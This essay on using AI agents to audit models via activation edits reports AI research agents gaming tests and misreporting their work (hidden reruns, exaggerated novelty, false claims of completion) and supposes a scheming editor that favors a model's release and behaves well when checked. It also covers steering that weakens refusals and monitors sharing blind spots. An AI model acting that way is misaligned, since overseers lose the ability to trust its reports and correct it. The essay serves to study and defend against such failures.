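HyperSteer's editor starts as a copy of the target model, and so do both halves of an NLA. This can be an advantage, since a trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of patches on Qwen3-8B better than a trained Llama model did. But a copy may also lack whatever the target lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations can't be put into words. For example, a model may be unable to describe its own hidden trigger even though other methods can detect it. If the target model recognizes tests by a cue of this kind, an editor copied from it might leave the cue in place.

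The best evidence for shared blind spots comes from models that read activations. Activation oracles trained on a model that hid a secret word were sometimes much worse at naming the word than an oracle trained on the original model. Models that edit activations may inherit these blind spots too, but this is an inference.

A judge can share the blind spot. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems with shared weights, data and training make correlated errors, so agreement among several checks may provide much less evidence than it seems to.

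Suppose an editor and a judge each overlook 20% of failed edits. If their errors are independent, both overlook the same failure only 4% of the time. If they instead share a blind spot that covers 10% of failures, and their other errors are independent, both overlook the same failure about 11% of the time, even though each still overlooks 20% overall. An auditor who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of failures missed by both almost threefold.

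### A misleading report

AI research agents can misreport their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a model. Neither came close to a recent human method they had not seen, and both repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were.

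The same thing could happen in an audit without any false statement. Suppose an edit that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to work in a small test. If an agent tries the edit at twenty strengths and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to work (1 − 0.95²⁰). A report on that strength alone would be accurate but misleading.

How often agents cheat probably depends on the task and the supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Two-thirds of these were lucky reruns, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. Bowkis and colleagues cite higher rates on coding tasks that can't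 be solved, with Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely stating that it had finished 29% of the time.

An auditor may unknowingly set an impossible task, because there may be no edit that removes the model's suspicion without damaging its other behavior. The agent should then report failure, but the evidence from coding suggests that its reports are least reliable when a task is impossible.

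An honest agent could still judge the experiment badly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. A commenter on the post objected that neither side had enough time, since people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used little computation.

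On experiments with a clear score, models do much better. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments for eight machine-learning tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So an agent may be good at finding the edit that most reduces measured suspicion, but worse at deciding whether measured suspicion is the right thing to reduce.

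### An editor with aims of its own

In the cases so far, the editor tries to do what the auditor asked, or at least to get a good score. It might instead have a goal that the audit threatens. An agent whose goal was to get the target model released, for example because it was an earlier version of the same system, could choose edits and examples that favor release.

This risk is an inference, since none of the experiments above found an agent doing this. The 2.4% cheating rate also helps little in estimating it because, as Chen and colleagues point out, their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, separately from the ordinary difficulty of checking research. The distinction matters to an auditor because a spot check may happen to catch ordinary errors, while a scheming agent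 might behave better whenever it expected one.

The risk also depends on the kind of editor. HyperSteer only produces a vector, so it has little opportunity to plan, whereas an agent can choose what to measure, see the results and write the conclusion.

### An edit that weakens safeguards

The edit in the audit is meant to reveal bad behavior, but it could also cause it. Steering vectors often overlap with the direction for refusal. If the edited model blackmails Kyle, it may be because it no longer suspects a test, which would be a finding about the model, or because the edit weakened the effect of the training that made it decline, which would be a side effect.

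There is strong evidence that steering can make a model less safe. Steering towards ordinary personality traits and steering with LatentQA's decoder have both weakened models' refusals. Sun and colleagues warn that people could use HyperSteer to bypass a model's safety mechanisms or to make it persuade users of falsehoods.

An editor that accepts plain language lowers the skill needed to do such damage, though a user still needs access to the target model's activations. During an audit, a laboratory therefore needs to protect the edited model at least as well as the original, and the vectors may be sensitive too.

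### The case for delegating

Auditing one model may take hundreds of tests, each with several edits, strengths and controls, and few people can do this work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues more generally that making very advanced AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce.

Agents are already cheap enough to make more of this work possible. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000 and closed 97% of the gap between a baseline method and a model trained on correct labels. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid human researchers $150.

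The agents' work can also be high quality. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On all ten problems, their top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods and the researchers couldn't, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the results show that agents can do useful safety work when there is a good way to measure success.

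They may be able to work on models stronger than themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8, raising its score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated, so that the model could not raise its score just by recognizing the audit.

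Activation edits are relatively safe to delegate because they are reversible. An auditor can remove the vector, or save it and apply it again later, whereas a conversation with a human expert about a hunch is hard to repeat.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences correct their mistakes through later experiments, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Later experiments can't reverse a release decision in the same way.

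This suggests delegating the parts of the audit that others can check. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can give even untrusted AIs tasks scored by an easily verified number, including auditing games, as long as people decide which numbers matter. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for, partly because subtle misalignment could do different amounts of damage in each. An agent could run the blackmail test with a thousand edits, and a person would still decide what counts as behaving "as if it were not being tested".

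### Records and replays

The audit record should include every edit the agent tried, even those that failed, with each edit's layers, tokens, strength and raw answers. Without the failed edits, a reader can't tell whether a successful edit was one of two attempts or one of two hundred.

A complete record can still mislead its readers. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research by agents at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who went through them often formed wrong or biased impressions.

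Making the agent commit to a plan in advance helps. Chen and colleagues required a short paper on each method before training and locked it so that the agent couldn't change its explanation after seeing the results. One monitor checked the code for rule violations, and another compared it with the paper. Any change to the code needed new approval. The monitors used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may have missed some of the problems that the agents missed. In the blackmail audit, the agent could state beforehand how it interprets the request, which edits it will try and what result would count as failure.

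Replaying the edit on fresh runs is the best protection against lucky results. If the agent tried twenty strengths and reported the one that happened to look best, the effect will usually disappear. The replay may need the same software and settings, since small numerical differences changed how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers in the reward experiment. Replay won't reveal that the agent misread the request, because the wrong edit will have the same effect again.

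### A second editor and planted answers

A second editor can catch a misread request if that editor was built from a different model and different data. If both editors are given the same request, and one edit leaves the model declining to blackmail Kyle while the other makes it agree, the auditor knows that at least one edit did something unintended. When two editors agree, that is much weaker evidence that they read the request correctly if both were trained on text from the same model.

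A method that doesn't edit activations would be a better comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more like real use. For instance, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Across eleven evaluations, the model's measured suspicion of being tested stayed the same or fell, although some differences were within the noise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario, and that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness. A rewritten prompt contains no vector that could weaken refusal, and the auditor can read it.

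A laboratory can test the whole procedure on models it has trained to behave in known ways. It could train one copy of a model to blackmail people only when it doesn't suspect a test, and another copy never to do so, then ask the agent to audit both without telling it which is which. The first copy tests for missed problems, and the second for false alarms. This is the most direct check on an editor's honesty and skill together, because the laboratory knows what the report should conclude.

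However, it takes many models with planted problems to establish that an agent is reliable. If an agent finds the problem in each of 20 independent cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, since an agent with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of finding all 20 (0.86²⁰). Planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones, and an agent with its own aims might recognize that it is being tested.

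### What a person should approve

Sun and colleagues suggest keeping a person involved in the use of HyperSteer. How much this helps depends on what the person is asked to approve. Bowkis and colleagues argue that approval is a poor sign of correctness when people's judgment is unreliable, and that training AI systems to win approval leaves mainly the errors people don't notice. A well-written final report is therefore one of the worst things for that person to rely on.

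The auditor can judge smaller, more concrete things better. Before the audit, the auditor can check the two prompts that define "tested" and "not tested", or a written list of how the model should behave if the edit works. Afterwards, the auditor can read full transcripts chosen at random, with and without the edit, instead of examples the agent selected. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured suspicion with the NLA, two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the automatic grader. This took far less work than grading everything by hand, and it tested the grader on material that people could read.
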